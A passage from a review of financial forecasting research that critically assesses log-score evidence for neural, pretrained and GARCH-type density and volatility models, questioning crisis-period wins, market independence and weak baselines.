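Both studies report their most impressive win counts for the crisis period. In the neural study, the refined 30-epoch network had the best log score in all eight markets during the first half of 2020. Its margins were small, however. Over the 119 to 126 crisis days in each market, it led the Student-t by between 1.6 and about 5 log-score points. Three of the four networks stayed in every market's confidence set, so the data do not show which of the three is best.

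Averaged over the eight markets, the refined 30-epoch network's lead over the Student-t also came entirely from those six months. It gained 2.6 points in that time and lost about 0.4 on the remaining days, which left it 2.2 ahead over the full period. On the S&P 500 it finished behind the Student-t. There is better evidence that the refined 200-epoch network is useful in ordinary markets, since about 60% of its average lead came from outside the crisis.

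For realized measures, many of the 26 wins were near ties. In 11 of the 26 markets, the best new model led the best benchmark by less than one point, and the median lead was about 1.5 points. The plain average stayed in the confidence set in 20 of the 29 markets. The study used 75% sets too, so the best model could be missing from as many as seven of the 29 sets.

The 29 markets are also not independent tests. Fourteen of the indices are European, four are American and two are Indian. Two of the European indices are from Madrid, and most companies in the Euro Stoxx 50 also appear in other indices on the list. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, 29 markets are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, barely more than the 1.8 for eight markets. All 29 also went through the same crash, so a model that happened to forecast high volatility in late February 2020 would have scored better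 on almost all of them.

Both studies also use a crisis period chosen in hindsight. The study of realized measures at least starts it on a date known at the time, 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency.

The full-period results deserve more weight. They strongly support fat tails on all eight indices and modestly support a learned density. They show no general advantage in log score from replacing the plain average of realized measures with a more sophisticated method.

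### Pretrained models and individual stocks

The networks above are trained from scratch in each window. A pretrained time-series model has learned from a large collection of other series and can forecast a new one with little or no further training. *DELPHYNE* (2025) introduces such a model and tests its density forecasts on daily returns of 14 large S&P 500 stocks from 2021 to 2023. The financial data used for pretraining end in 2019, so they exclude the test years.

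Without further training, the version that had seen only financial data had a mean log score of −1.750 (the paper reports scores with the opposite sign). GARCH with Student-t innovations scored within 0.002 of that. Two other pretrained models, which lacked the extra financial data, scored about −1.776. A version pretrained on both kinds of data scored −1.762 before further training and −1.741 after further training on stock returns from 1996 to 2019. The latter score is about 0.01 a day better than GARCH's, or roughly 8 points per stock over the three years.

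This is a respectable gain, although 14 stocks from one index over three years are a small sample. The same model looks more impressive when judged by squared error in forecasting squared returns, which was at least 9% lower than GARCH's, though a few volatile days could account for much of that difference.

Evidence on variance forecasts alone is less favourable to pretraining. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* tested nine pretrained models on 50 assets and found that six failed to beat Log-HAR at any horizon. The best model's QLIKE was 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's at the daily horizon, but this advantage disappeared after the level of every model's forecasts was adjusted. The worst model's loss was 53.5% higher than Log-HAR's.

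Wang and Rachev report a far larger lead for their neural jump model on S&P 500 stocks from 2020 to 2024. With returns in decimals, its mean log score was 2.598, compared with 2.456 for the best GARCH-type model. They describe the gap as a 5.77% improvement, but that percentage depends on the units of the returns.

The baselines make this lead hard to believe. Plain GARCH scored 1.662, which is 0.70 a day below a classical jump model whose parameters never change. On the S&P 500 index, by contrast, Geweke and Amisano found that GARCH with normal innovations beat a constant-variance normal by 0.136 a day. GARCH probably failed to fit some of the stocks here, since it lost so badly to a model with constant parameters. The same network without jumps is a more informative baseline. It scored 2.445, which is 0.153 below the version with jumps, but that gap measures the gain over a normal distribution,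 and a Student-t might have captured much of it.

Wang and Rachev's Diebold–Mariano statistic against the best GARCH-type model is 31 in absolute value, apparently from pooling 143,016 stock-days, or about 114 stocks a day. If the score differences had a correlation of only 0.2 between stocks on the same day, the statistic would fall to about 6. The lead would still be significant, so the weak baselines and the winsorized returns are bigger problems.

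Two studies from 2026 report more typical results. *Fitting Dynamic Conditional Densities to Cross-Sectional Returns with Persistent Tail Intensities* tests whether it helps to let the frequency of extreme returns persist from day to day. It uses 19 panels, each covering the returns of many stocks at once. One version of the model had a better log score than its benchmark in 11 panels, and another did in 14. For Japanese stocks in the Nikkei 225, the log score improved by about 0.003 a day, and the loss for the 1% quantile fell by 7%. For S&P 500 stocks with their main common movement removed, the persistence was clear in the estimation sample, but the out-of-sample log scores were slightly worse.

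*Split-Session Cluster GARCH for Overnight and Intraday Returns* (2026) evaluates forecasts for the overnight and daytime returns of six assets over 753 days from 2022 to 2024. Models with normal innovations did poorly. The best model let tail thickness differ between sessions and between sectors, and had a total predictive log-likelihood of −9,925. A more flexible version with a separate tail thickness for each return series did worse and fell outside the model confidence set.
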